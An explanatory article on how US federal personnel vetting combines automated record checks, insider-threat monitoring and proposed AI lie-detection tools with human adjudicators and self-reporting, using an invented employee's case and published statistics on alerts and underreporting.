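# Automated red flags and human adjudication in personnel screening

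## From a record to a decision about a person

Employers and governments use personnel screening to decide whether to trust someone with a job, access to a building or secret information. People once did the checks by hand, using forms, letters to former employers and visits to neighbours. Software now does much of this work. A program compares a person's details with court, credit or travel records, or tracks what they do on the employer's computers, and raises a flag to signal that something may need attention, though a flag is not a finding that anything is wrong. The person also provides facts about themselves, on a form or when something happens (a self-report). Human reviewers then decide what the flags and self-reports mean.

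The United States federal government runs one of the largest systems of this kind, called personnel vetting, and publishes an unusual amount of data about it. Vetting determines whether a person may see classified information or hold a sensitive post, whether they are suitable for government work, and whether they may enter an agency's buildings and computer systems, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to Congress for its audit body, the Government Accountability Office. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, does most of this work. It conducts 95 percent of all federal background investigations, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting*, and makes 85 percent of national security clearance decisions, according to a later DCSA fact sheet also titled *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

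### One employee, step by step

A defence contractor offers Joan Pruett, an invented radar engineer, a job that requires a Top Secret clearance, the government's ruling that she is eligible to see information at that level. She cannot ask for a clearance herself. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research institute RAND, explains that the process begins with a conditional job offer and a sponsor. At this point, the sponsor passes on only a request to vet her.

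Joan then fills in a long questionnaire about her past and gives her fingerprints. Every later check depends on what she writes, since a wrong name or birth date can make the software search the wrong person's records. A lie or an omission can by itself keep her from getting the clearance. Small mistakes cause delays. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, shows that investigating agencies sent back 2.9 percent of cases between April and June 2026 for faults such as missing fingerprints, and that each took an average of 12.5 days to fix.

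After receiving the form, the sponsoring agency runs database checks on Joan's identity, citizenship, credit and police record. Suppose the credit check returns an unpaid debt. This is a flag, and the record passed on lists the creditor, amount and date but gives no explanation. The agency may still let Joan start work under a preliminary determination, a temporary approval that it can withdraw at any time. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) put the share of new staff who start this way at about 80 percent, though only around half of agencies had supplied figures.

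An investigator now receives the questionnaire and the results of the checks, looks up further records, and interviews Joan and people who know her. Joan says the debt is a hospital bill she has been disputing with her insurer, and produces the letters. The investigator compiles a file but does not rule on her explanation. For high-risk posts like hers, compiling the file took an average of 82 days in the same quarter, against a target of 45.

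The file goes to an adjudicator, a trained government official authorized to decide whether the established facts make a person ineligible. This decision is called adjudication. The adjudicator weighs Joan's file against national guidelines, concludes that a disputed hospital bill is no reason to distrust her, and grants eligibility. From that day, Joan is in continuous vetting, which means that software keeps checking records about her for as long as she holds the clearance.

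Three years later the police charge her with drunk driving. William Lietzau, then DCSA's director, told reporters that a charge like that would reach the agency the next day (Stars and Stripes, 2021). The software matches the record to Joan and sends DCSA an alert, which is a flag about someone already in post. Joan must also report the charge herself. An analyst does the triage, the first sorting of flags into those to drop and those to pursue. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, the agency asks whether the alert is "valid and worthy of further investigation". If the driver was another Joan Pruett, the matter should end there. Otherwise investigators gather the police report, the court's ruling and her own account, and hand them to an adjudicator, who can leave her clearance in place, suspend it or revoke it. The agency can also work with her to deal with the problem, which is more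 likely for a single offence that she reported promptly.

An alert has no legal force of its own. *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee*, an employers' guide on a job board for people with clearances, distinguishes it from an interim suspension and from a final adverse decision, and only the final decision leads to a hearing. Appeal rights and deadlines vary by agency. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that LaToya Coleman of the contractor MANTECH told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. Coleman speaks for an industry that wants its staff available sooner, and the article has no count of the people affected. If her account is right, an alert can still keep someone like Joan from moving before any adjudicator has looked at it.

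### Four settings for the same chain

Joan's case involves two settings that are easy to confuse. In first vetting, the government knows little about the applicant and gives them little or no access until it has checked their background. It examines their whole life at once, and an investigator may interview them even if no database returned anything. A mistaken flag usually leads to a delayed or lost job offer.

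Continuous vetting covers people whom an adjudicator has already approved, so a mistaken flag threatens their current job. Software checks seven kinds of information, which Walsh and colleagues list as terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and matters specific to the agency. A human looks at a case only when the software finds something, or when the person or a colleague reports something.

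Insider-threat monitoring covers conduct at work. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. An employer worried about insiders may log which files staff open, copy or print, and when. The flag is typically a departure from a usual pattern, such as an engineer downloading hundreds of drawings on a Sunday. The reviewer is an analyst or security officer, who may know that the engineer has a deadline on Monday, which could explain the download. DCSA lists insider-threat analysis as a separate function from continuous vetting, though the findings of one can matter to the other.

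Ordinary employers mostly buy their screening. A background-check company searches criminal and employment records and sells the employer a report, or hiring software scores and filters applications before anyone reads them. Martin and Mercer count recruitment and selection among the tasks that organisations now give to AI tools. The reviewer is usually a recruiter or line manager with many other duties, who loses very little by rejecting a doubtful candidate when there are other applicants.

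### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

Until recently, the federal government rechecked clearance holders by repeating the background investigation every five to ten years. Between investigations, it relied heavily on people to report their own troubles or their colleagues'. Someone who fell into debt or committed a crime a year after approval could go unnoticed for most of a decade. Martin and Mercer observe that most known insiders became active after they joined and that deliberate infiltration is less common, which is a reason not to concentrate screening on applicants. But known insiders are those who were caught, and skilled infiltrators would be under-represented among them.

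There was also a backlog of investigations. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2024) heard that a Top Secret clearance had at one point taken about two years on average. In 2018 the Performance Accountability Council began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. Its first phase cut the backlog, and its larger aim was to replace periodic investigations with automated checks.

Officials argued for the change by citing individual cases. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* recounts two of Lietzau's. In one, a criminal-records check found a fugitive warrant for attempted murder over an incident the day before. DCSA contacted the police, and the person was arrested. The person's next reinvestigation was not due for another five and a half years. In the other, an alert three days after a person's enrolment identified them as the subject of another agency's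 terrorism investigation. These cases show that the checks can be fast and that a fixed timetable could have left both matters unexamined for years. But they are two successes chosen by an agency director, so they don't show how often alerts are this useful.

The council meant to finish the reform by the end of fiscal year 2026 and now aims for the end of fiscal year 2028. Czyz attributes the slip partly to delays in the National Background Investigation Services, the computer system on which the reform depends. A third of the agencies that her office surveyed for a 2025 report said that those delays had disrupted continuous vetting. Despite the delay, DCSA withdrew its periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, after agencies' requests for them had fallen from 7,716 in the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 to 73 in the third quarter of 2026. However, DCSA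 (2026) told contractors in May that all their cleared staff must still submit a fresh questionnaire every five years, whatever their level of eligibility.

According to the council's latest quarterly report, for April to June 2026, continuous vetting covered 78 percent of the workforce due to come under it, up from 74 percent a quarter earlier. Among "public trust" staff, whose posts could damage confidence in government but do not involve national security, the figure was 54 percent, up from 35, although the deadline for enrolling all of them had passed in September 2025. Walsh and colleagues tell applicants that all employees, contractors and service members are already in the system, but the council's count contradicts this. Some of the next rise may come from a smaller public trust population, which the council expects to see in agencies' updated figures after cuts to the federal workforce.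 Enrolment of low-risk staff is due to begin in 2027, and full coverage is due in September 2028.

The council's chart of the overall percentages has a scale from 4.4 million to 5 million but gives no exact count for any quarter. Jamison reports a DCSA official's statement that about 948,000 industry employees are enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a lower total of about 3.8 million people. Both figures could be right, since the official may have counted only DCSA's own service, or the council's scale may include people who are due for enrolment but not yet enrolled.

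The checks included in enrolment have also changed over time. The version that covered all Defense Department clearance holders in 2021 drew on fewer sources than later versions. DCSA (2022) described the next stage as adding suspicious financial activity and foreign travel to the criminal and terrorism checks. National security staff are now at that stage, and the council expects to move them to the full version in fiscal year 2028.

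### The claim that a human decision contains machine error

Officials respond to worries about automation by saying that people will still make the decisions. In its June Strategic Execution Plan, DCSA (2026) promises that technology will speed the work while "people will own every trust decision". Mark Nehmer, an analytics chief at the agency, said at a conference the same month that the agency wants AI to "make these little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human", who receives a package of evidence and reaches the conclusion. Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026) reported the remark and noted that he did not specify the AI systems involved.

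The assurance rests on a general claim, which employers and lawmakers make well beyond Washington, that the software's errors do limited harm because a human decides. There are two kinds of error. A false alarm is a flag on a person who, on full review, gives no cause for action. A miss occurs when the software never flags, or a reviewer wrongly clears, a person who does give cause. A human decision can limit the harm from both kinds only if at least five conditions are met.

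1. The reviewer has the information. If Joan's alert shows the charge and leaves out the court's dismissal of it, an adjudicator with nothing else to go on will repeat the database's mistake in good faith. Where software also assembles the evidence, the reviewer needs a way to see what it left out.

2. The reviewer has the time. Overturning a flag can mean ringing a county court and waiting a week for the answer, while accepting it can take a minute. Czyz reports that alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 by the third quarter of 2025, so the hours available for each one matter a great deal.

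3. The reviewer has the authority to dismiss the flag. Formal power may not be enough. An analyst who can pass an alert upward without comment, but who must defend in writing every alert they drop and will take the blame if one proves serious, has a strong reason to pass it upward.

4. The reviewer judges independently of the flag. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. An adjudicator who sees "high risk" at the top of the screen before opening Joan's file may read the file for confirmation. The agency then has one judgment with two signatures, and the second adds little protection.

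5. Someone also looks for errors among the people whom the software did not flag. A reviewer whose work consists of alerts can undo a false alarm but has no occasion to notice a miss. If a colleague of Joan's has a conviction in a county whose records reach no database, no alert arises and there is nothing to review. The same gap opens where software approves a case by itself, as a federal service called eVetting already does for simpler ones. To find such errors, an agency would have to investigate a sample of unflagged people in full, or trace misconduct that came to light by other routes back to the checks that missed it.

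## What a machine-generated red flag is

Every flag links a person to an item of data that a rule or model singled out. The data may be about someone else, out of date, or accurate but harmless. A reviewer can correct a flag only if they can check it, and some kinds of flag come with much better evidence than others.

An allegation comes from a person who believes or claims that someone did wrong. If a colleague reports that Joan Pruett took drawings home, an investigator can ask him what he saw and whether he wanted her job. Software that flags Joan's downloads has no beliefs about her and can't answer questions, so the investigator has to work from the data. A finding is a conclusion an authorised person reaches after weighing the evidence. An official can make a finding about whether Joan drove drunk only after confirming that she was the driver and checking what the court decided.

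A risk score is a number meant to sum up how much concern a person raises overall. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, a US government laboratory's review for nuclear facilities, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) distinguish scoring people from identifying specific issues. Someone can verify whether software has correctly identified an issue, such as an undeclared conviction. A score for overall trustworthiness is harder to test because trustworthiness is a subjective judgment and few insiders have been discovered. Baweja and colleagues warn that performance may be an insurmountable obstacle for scoring systems. An organisation can still turn a score into a flag by setting a cut-off, say 80 out of 100. The score may combine a credit record, an old job and a court case, and the reviewer may not know which of them mattered.

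The same review holds that nobody should use AI to predict insider threats, because they are so rare and a false alarm does so much harm. This is hard to reconcile with the risk scores it describes, which are meant to reflect a person's "likelihood to be of concern". The government has explored such scores too. In a budget request, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (2023) listed $8.1 million of earlier spending on models for a "risk rating tool".

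### A record linked to a name

Joan's drunk-driving alert began as a record match. The software takes identifying details from her questionnaire, such as her name, birth date and Social Security number, and puts them in a standard form so that "Pruett, Joan" and "JOAN PRUETT" count as equal. It then compares them with police and court records. Two records about the same person often disagree, because clerks mistype dates and people change their names. So the software scores how likely each pair is to concern the same person, as Baweja and colleagues describe, and an analyst reviews the likely matches. Agreement on a Social Security number should raise the score much more than agreement on a common first name.

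The typical error is matching an employee to someone else's record. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 American adults are named Michael Brown. If their births are spread over fifty years, or about 18,000 dates, each man has nearly a one-in-four chance of sharing his full birth date with another. A low cut-off on the confidence score attributes more strangers' crimes to staff, while a high one misses more records that are theirs. Fingerprints would settle many doubtful cases. But Heather Green, then a senior vetting official at DCSA, said in 2024 that the agency's criminal data source was not yet biometric, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*.

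A correct match can also mislead if the record is stale. Police log an arrest the day it happens, but a court may drop the charge months later without anyone updating the database the software searches. Faster detection adds to this problem. Green's colleague Mark Livingston said that DCSA now discovers derogatory information, the vetting term for facts that could count against a person, seven years and one month sooner for Secret clearances than under periodic reinvestigation. That is a large gain for security, but it also means the agency often learns of a case before anyone knows the outcome, so an analyst who closes the file early may be judging an unresolved accusation.

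A record match is among the easiest flags to check if the alert names the court and the case, because the reviewer can then ask for the original document. It also helps to see which details matched and which did not, since a score of 92 percent alone does not show that the middle names differ. Baweja and colleagues recommend that such systems show why they flagged a record and that staff write down their reasons for overruling a flag. Having this evidence does not guarantee that reviewers will catch false matches. Software for research funders can use similar matching to link scientists to foreign institutions through co-authorship and affiliation.

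### A debt above a set sum

For a threshold rule, a person chooses an item in a record and a limit for it. The software then compares the two for everyone it covers, without estimating any likelihood. If the rule is to flag any unpaid debt over $10,000 (an invented figure), the software flags a debt of $10,001 but not one of $9,999.

Such a rule is consistent and easy to explain, but it doesn't account for why the debt exists, what the person earns or whether they are paying it off. It treats Joan's disputed hospital bill the same as a gambling debt. A rule about single debts can also miss someone who owes $5,000 to each of six lenders and is in worse financial trouble than many of the people it flags.

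The reviewer can see exactly why the rule produced the flag and can easily confirm the debt. But often, as in Joan's case, only the person who owes it can explain it. If the reviewer has to decide without asking that person, confirming the amount will not help them judge whether the debt is a concern.

### Behaviour that departs from a pattern

Insider-threat monitoring software looks for anomalies, meaning behaviour unlike a person's own past or unlike that of their peers. It often can't search for a forbidden act, because insiders have permission to open the files they might steal. The software collects records of logins, file transfers or door entries over some weeks, works out what is normal, and measures how far each new day's activity differs from it.

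A simple anomaly score is today's count minus the usual count, divided by the usual day-to-day spread. Suppose the engineer with the Monday deadline opens 40 drawings on an average day, with a standard deviation (the common measure of spread) of 15. If he opens 340 that Sunday, his score is (340 − 40) ÷ 15, or 20. A security team that had set its cut-off at 4 would receive an alert. To compare staff with their peers, the software may sort them into groups with similar habits, a method called clustering, and measure each person's distance from the centre of their group. Commercial systems use far more elaborate models based on the same idea. Baweja and colleagues give the example of Darktrace, a security company whose product looks for unusual logins and data transfers.

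The score measures how unusual an act is, not how harmful it is, so the typical false alarm is an innocent change of routine, such as a new project or a return from leave. Comparing people with their peers works poorly for anyone whose job has no real equivalent, such as the only translator in a team of engineers. Cultural differences and neurodivergent behaviour can also raise flags. The score can also miss theft, because a thief who copies a few more files each week can slowly raise his own baseline, and the baseline of one who began stealing in his first month may include theft from the start.

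It is uncertain how well this works on real insiders. Because so few incidents are known, evaluators use substitute measures that may not reflect performance in practice. One model cited in the review classified anomalies with 99 percent accuracy, but on a computer simulation of a research reactor. That is weak evidence of how it would perform in an office, where a deadline can change everyone's habits at once.

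The range of data is wide and growing. The Pentagon's insider-threat centre draws on personnel management, law enforcement, counterintelligence and the monitoring of staff activity on defence networks, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which wanted the system to take in data automatically. Biometric Update says the design combines insider-threat data, continuous vetting alerts and personnel analytics in a single platform. Cleared contractors must run their own insider-threat programmes, and in May the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (2026) reminded them of the minimum standards. Combining sources could give an analyst more context, but it could also produce two flags that look independent when both came from one mistaken record.

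An anomaly alert should state the behaviour that triggered it. Baweja and colleagues ask that alerts give the specific indicators and clearly separate what the system observed from what it inferred. An analyst who receives a list of 340 drawings opened between two and four on Sunday can check the log and ring the engineer's manager. If the alert reads only "possible data theft, 0.93", the analyst has to reconstruct the case, and examining a neural network's internal workings may not help. Even a full log doesn't record motive, which the manager may be able to explain.

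### Text that software reads

Some evidence about people is text, such as emails, social media posts and interview notes. To build a text classifier, developers collect examples that people have already labelled, for instance as threatening or harmless, and a program adjusts its settings until its output fits the labels. It then gives each new text a probability and flags those above a cut-off. Spanish police have used one such system, VeriPol, to flag possibly false robbery reports from patterns in the written statements, according to Digital Trends' *The Pentagon wants an AI lie detector, despite an old problem*. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can do similar work from a written instruction, such as to list any mention of foreign contacts, and can also summarise what it found.

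The software typically errs by misreading the text. It may mistake a joke, a quotation or a song lyric for a statement of intent, or attribute to the writer a view the writer was mocking. A language model can also include a detail in its summary that was not in the text.

The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency budgeted $9.25 million over fiscal years 2022 and 2023 for pilots and research on public social media posts, which it regarded as a source of information about allegiance and foreign influence. It said posts would never be the sole basis for a decision. Allegiance is much harder to establish from a written record than debt is, because it depends on what the writer meant. A reviewer can often settle the question quickly with the original post, its date and the surrounding conversation, but has no way to test the model's interpretation when given only the label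 "hostile to the government."

### Scores for truthfulness

Software can also score whether a person seems to be lying, using readings of the body, face, voice or choice of words. A reviewer cannot verify such a score by contacting a court or checking a log.

The polygraph is the older instrument for this purpose. It records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweat while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner then compares the reactions to neutral and pointed questions. Fear or anger can produce the same reactions as deceit. George Maschke had held a security clearance for over 11 years when he applied to the FBI, and he says he told the truth in his 1995 polygraph test. In Undark's *Polygraphs Aren't Very Accurate. Are There Better Options?* (2026), he recounts that the examiner told him the machine indicated deception about classified information and foreign contacts. This is only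 his side of the story, but a person in his position has no document to produce in reply, whereas Joan had one for her debt.

According to *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Pentagon's DCSA has asked for $30.3 million over five years, starting with $6.42 million in 2027, to modernise the polygraph through a programme called Polygraph Next or Polygraph+. Congress has not yet approved the request. The money would pay for contactless sensors, AI scoring and "decision aids", for use in staff vetting and insider-threat detection. In 2023 the Pentagon chose two companies to build prototypes. One says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and the other tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity.

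There is dispute over how far the research also extends to speech and faces. Defense News obtained slides from 2021 to 2025 through an open records request. They show that the Air Force, DCSA and university laboratories had worked since 2019 on models to detect emotion and "deceptive speech". The Air Force trained an early model on text from Twitter and Reddit, among other sources. A flowchart from May 2025 shows a computer-generated interviewer facing a clearance applicant. A camera and microphone feed several language models, which gauge the applicant's emotional state, while a human investigator watches and types in the questions. Another slide lists a goal of 75 percent accuracy in interpreting an interviewee's feelings.

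DCSA gave a narrower description in a statement that the outlet reported in October 2026. It said active research for the "Modernizing Polygraph" effort does not involve generative AI, large language models, coding of facial expressions, analysis of fleeting "micro-expressions" or voice analysis. The Air Force and the university that drew the flowchart have no part in the current phase. DCSA will keep watching these technologies for possible later use. The agency did not address the other models that scan spoken and written language for signs of deception, and it declined to explain the project's scope. The exclusions also do not cover software that scores pulse or skin temperature, which remains in the budget request. The Pentagon has therefore ruled out the most criticized methods, at least for this project and for now, but has kept the idea of a machine-made score.

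Officials had defended the wider research in July. One told Defense News that AI allows "standardized, objective data analysis" and is "a force multiplier for our human investigators, not a replacement". Farakh Zaman of the Air Force's research office said the algorithms might point investigators to answers that need clarification, though he wanted further testing before anyone fielded a prototype. The case for the research is reasonable, since human examiners differ in skill and software could score the same chart the same way every time. A score that combines many measurements might also be harder to cheat. Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l'IA* mentions an old trick in which the subject hides a tack in a shoe and uses the pain to inflate reactions to neutral questions.

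Critics mainly object that there may be nothing reliable to measure. David Markowitz, who studies deception at Michigan State University, told Defense News that there are no reliable cues for detecting it and very little evidence that micro-expressions reveal lying. People who judge by face and body language are right around 50 to 55 percent of the time, little better than chance. In Qubit's Hungarian report *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026), Sophie van der Zee of Erasmus University Rotterdam similarly says that no sign of lying appears in everyone, every time. In an older review, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, called voice stress analysis "useless". According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, JASON's view was that the polygraph beats chance in questions about a specific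 incident but does not work for screening.

A model that scores lies has to learn from examples in which somebody knows who lied. Laboratory experimenters know because they tell half the volunteers to lie, but the volunteers risk little if they fail. In a real clearance interview, where the stakes are high, usually nobody knows. If developers used past examiners' verdicts as labels, the software would learn to copy the examiners, including their mistakes. Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, raises the lack of a reliable way to tell who lied in the Qubit report. According to a Pentagon official, the department's models were trained mainly on laboratory studies with volunteers, so their accuracy on real applicants is uncertain.

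Consistent scoring does not answer either objection. If a chart holds only weak evidence of lying, software that reads every chart the same way will produce consistent but still weak evidence. Digital Trends notes that DCSA has published nothing to show that machine learning overcomes this limit. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents people in clearance disputes, worries about the effect on the examiner. The machine now records the body's reactions, and a human forms an opinion about them. With AI scoring, he told Defense News, the human would receive an opinion along with the readings. The examiner would have no outside fact to check that opinion against, and so would have less reason to depart from it than the analyst who can look up Joan's court record.

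### Eye-movement tests

Eye-movement tests have produced better laboratory results, though the field evidence is mixed. The best-known product is EyeDetect, from the Utah company Converus. Infrared cameras record a person's pupils and eye movements while they answer questions on a screen, and software turns the measurements into a "credibility score". Congress added $3 million for this research in each of fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried the method on staff in specialised training, and budget documents called the results mixed, according to Biometric Update. The Pentagon's credibility-assessment centre then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write a scoring algorithm that the government would own, and trials continued in Texas.

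One of Converus's advisers said in 2020 that he did not use the system. He said the database was still small and came mostly from one laboratory, and that he would be reluctant to use the system in the field until others had replicated the results (quoted in The Intercept, 2023).

*Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with a different eye-tracking method. Twenty volunteers in Poland carried out a staged theft of exam questions while 19 others waited. Everyone then looked at pictures, some of which showed details that only the thief would recognise, such as the bag that held the copied questions. The eye-tracking method classified 94.9 percent of the volunteers correctly. The polygraph classified 88.2 percent correctly, after the researchers left out five people whose tests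 the examiner found inconclusive. With so few participants, the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

Even a larger study of this design would reveal little about job screening. The test detects recognition, so the examiner must already know several details of a particular crime. An official vetting Joan wants to know whether she has ever mishandled secrets, but has no particular crime in mind and so no details, such as a picture of a bag, to show her. As of 2025, Biometric Update found nothing in the directives on reporting and adjudication that authorised adjudicators to use eye-movement measurements or algorithmic credibility scores as evidence.

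## Self-reporting and its relation to automated checks

Automated checks rely on details that people give about themselves, and those details can change. If an employee marries and takes a new surname, a record check may miss her until she reports the change. This is one reason the government still collects information from staff it already monitors. Staff fill in a questionnaire at set times and must report certain events as they happen.

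### What people must disclose, and when

When Joan updates her questionnaire every five years, she also signs forms that let investigators request her records. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), the five years now run from the date of her last questionnaire instead of the date she entered continuous vetting. DCSA says it requires the update because current details improve the automated checks and save investigators the work of locating people.

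The Performance Accountability Council is replacing three self-report forms that are over 30 years old with a single Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, which has simpler questions. DCSA began using it for five-year updates in April 2026 and collected just over 300 in the first three months. Later versions will fill in some answers in advance. This should reduce clerical mistakes, but it would also change what can be learned from an answer, because someone who leaves a pre-filled debt in place hasn't volunteered it.

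Between questionnaires, staff must report events. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets vetting policy for national security posts, and its *Security Executive Agent Directive 3*, in force since June 2017, is the main rule on reporting. The directive covers employees, contractors and others who have access to classified information or hold a sensitive position. They must report an activity before it starts, or else as soon as possible afterwards.

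The list of reportable events grows with the level of access:

- Everyone covered must report private foreign travel in advance, any contact with a foreign intelligence service, and close or continuing ties with foreign nationals.
- People with Secret access must also report arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, treatment for alcohol or drugs, and attempts to blackmail them for classified information.
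- People with Top Secret access, like Joan, must add such things as a marriage, a live-in partner, a foreign bank account, a foreign roommate who stays over 30 days, and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more.

Many reportable events, such as marriage, are lawful, ordinary and not derogatory, but a person can lose their clearance for failing to report one. A report can also start an inquiry. ODNI tells staff that the agency may investigate and adjudicate what they disclose, as it would a problem found in a background investigation, and that they can appeal if they lose their eligibility.

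People can break these rules without meaning to. A column on ClearanceJobs, a job board for people with clearances, describes the requirements as murky when read alongside the questionnaire and each agency's own demands, and reports that the confusion has led to allegations of non-compliance. Foreign contacts are a good example, because the directive covers any contact in which a person exchanges personal information with a foreign national. Another ClearanceJobs column raises the question of whether anyone, especially a diplomat, could report every such contact in the internet era. DCSA has checked contractors' compliance with the directive in its security reviews since March 2022.

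Staff must also report on each other. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* treats this as part of the same continuing duty. ODNI's directive lists criminal conduct, drug misuse, alcohol abuse, unexplained wealth, misuse of government computers, refusal to follow security rules, and any activity that raises doubts about a colleague's eligibility. Recognizing most of these takes judgment. For example, someone may notice a colleague's new car without knowing that an inheritance paid for it.

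In the Defense Department, either kind of report normally goes to a security manager, who handles clearance matters for a unit or office. The security manager then enters an incident report in a central system, which brings the matter to an adjudicator.

### One charge, four combinations

Self-reports and automated checks may agree, or one may contain something the other lacks. A reviewer may therefore learn of Joan's drunk-driving charge from her self-report, an automated check, or both.

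If Joan tells her security officer about her drink-driving arrest the morning after, and an automated alert arrives the same day, the charge is both self-reported and flagged. Her report and the alert match on the date, the court and the offence, so the analyst has little reason to doubt that the charge is real or that Joan was the driver. The record does not show whether, as she claims, she had misjudged the effect of two glasses of wine.

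If she reports the charge and no alert arrives, the reviewer has only her version at first and will need the court papers. The alert may be missing because the court does not share its records or because a clerk mistyped her birth date. She has told the agency something it might never have discovered, which may count in her favour at adjudication. Her report can also show the people who run the automated check that it has a gap, if someone passes the report on.

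A charge that is flagged by the automated check but not self-reported is the hardest to interpret. Joan may have hidden it, forgotten to report it, or wrongly believed that she didn't have to report a charge the prosecutor dropped. She may have told a supervisor who never passed it on. The record may also be about another Joan Pruett. Finally, an alert can arrive a day after the charge, before an honest employee has returned to work and had a chance to report it.

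The alert looks the same in all these cases, so the reviewer has to ask whether the record is hers, when she learned of the charge and whom she told. If she had signed a questionnaire after the arrest denying that she had any charges, that would be much stronger evidence of concealment than silence over one weekend. The type of fact also matters, because people can easily forget a dormant foreign bank account but are unlikely to forget an arrest last month.

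Finally, there may be neither a self-report nor a flag. If Joan doesn't report the charge and the court's records reach no database, her file looks exactly like that of a colleague with no arrests. Only a third person's report or some later event would reveal the charge.

Official statistics cover two of these combinations. In its supplemental metrics, the Performance Accountability Council splits continuous vetting alerts into those about matters that the person or someone else had already reported and those "not previously known". It calls the second group "actionable", which is misleading because the split measures whether the information is new, not whether it proved relevant. A small debt that results in no action counts as actionable if nobody had reported it, while a serious assault that the employee reported the next day does not.

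The metric shows whether the checks bring in information that people had not provided. To show whether that information was useful, the council would need to publish how many new alerts led to a suspension, a revocation or help for the employee. The metric does not measure honesty, because it combines self-reports with reports by others, and because faster software would raise the share of new alerts even if everyone reported as promptly as before.

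### How much goes unreported

The best available measurement comes from *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019), a study by the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research office. The researchers started with events that the Defense Department already had on file for other purposes, mostly from 2014 to 2017, including positive drug tests, criminal investigations and discharges for misconduct. They used Social Security numbers to find the same people in the clearance system, then checked whether each event had a matching incident report.

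A report counted as a match if the security manager had filed it under a relevant heading, such as criminal conduct, and close enough in time to the event. For most events, the researchers tried limits of one, two and six months afterward. For discharges, they looked at the months before. They could date criminal investigations only by year, so they accepted reports from the same year or the next. The table gives the results under the most generous matching.

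| Event on file | Cases | No matching incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge for drugs | 20,875 | 65% |
| Army criminal investigation | 78,484 | 66% |
| Discharge for criminal misconduct | 27,368 | 80% |
| Discharge for alcoholism | 2,957 | 81% |
| Alleged sexual assault | 9,523 | 81% |
| Arrest | 687 | 86% |
| Protection order | 182 | 90% |
| Positive drug test | 64,918 | 91% |
| Arrest warrant | 118 | 94% |

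For warrants and protection orders, these percentages are calculated from the study's counts of matching reports (7 and 19), because the 14.3 percent it prints for both is inconsistent with those counts. The study's main range is 65 to 99 percent unreported, but the upper end depends on very strict matching. Dickerhoof and colleagues consider the lower figures more realistic for discharges, because a discharge can come many months after the incident that caused it.

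An incident report can come from the person involved, a colleague, a supervisor or a commander, and the study counts a case as unreported only when none of them got it into the system. These rates therefore do not measure how often employees are dishonest. For drug tests, the laboratory sends every positive result to the person's command within six days, and commanders have a duty to report it, so the researchers call commanders "a critical point of failure". Nearly all the people in the study were military, so the rates may not apply to civilians or contractors.

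The arrest figure is the most relevant to the human role in screening. An early version of continuous vetting flagged these arrests automatically, and a team confirmed that each record belonged to the right person and sent it to that person's command. For 86 percent of the arrests, no matching incident report followed within six months, so the information did not reach an adjudicator through the required channel in that time.

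That percentage probably overstates how often arrests in general go unreported. The team's job included checking whether other systems already held the information, which would have removed some promptly reported arrests. The researchers also could not tell how serious the unreported events were, or whether commanders had dealt with them locally. But a commander who handles an arrest privately has made a decision that belongs to an adjudicator. The study recommends looking into direct feeds from these databases to the clearance system, so that nobody in between can withhold a clearly reportable event.

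### Fear of what a report will cost

Direct feeds would not help with facts that people are afraid to tell anyone, and mental health is the best-studied example. ODNI's directive requires people with Secret or higher access to report their own alcohol and drug treatment, but it does not list ordinary mental-health care. Colleagues, however, must report apparent mental-health problems if they have reason to think these could affect someone's ability to protect secrets, though few colleagues have the training to judge that.

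Records from fiscal years 2010 to 2015 suggest that reviewers treated reports about psychological conditions more severely than other reports. Jaros, Tadle and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Mental Health Reporting Practices in Between Personnel Security Investigations*, analysed 295,674 incident reports from that period, about 6 percent of which concerned psychological conditions. Security managers suspended the person's access in 31 percent of these cases, compared with 25 percent of the others. Among cases with an adjudication outcome, the outcome was favourable in 37 percent of those concerning psychological conditions, compared with 55 percent of the others.

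This does not mean that seeing a therapist endangers a clearance. Most of the psychological reports concerned suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts or depression, and the cases that ended well were more likely to mention treatment. A later study, summarised in PERSEREC's *Selected Reports*, looked at suicide-related reports from fiscal year 2016 and found that about 12 percent of people lost their eligibility, much the same as in other cases. The process took longer, at 7.9 months compared with 5.4, and a long wait can be a serious hardship for someone already in distress.

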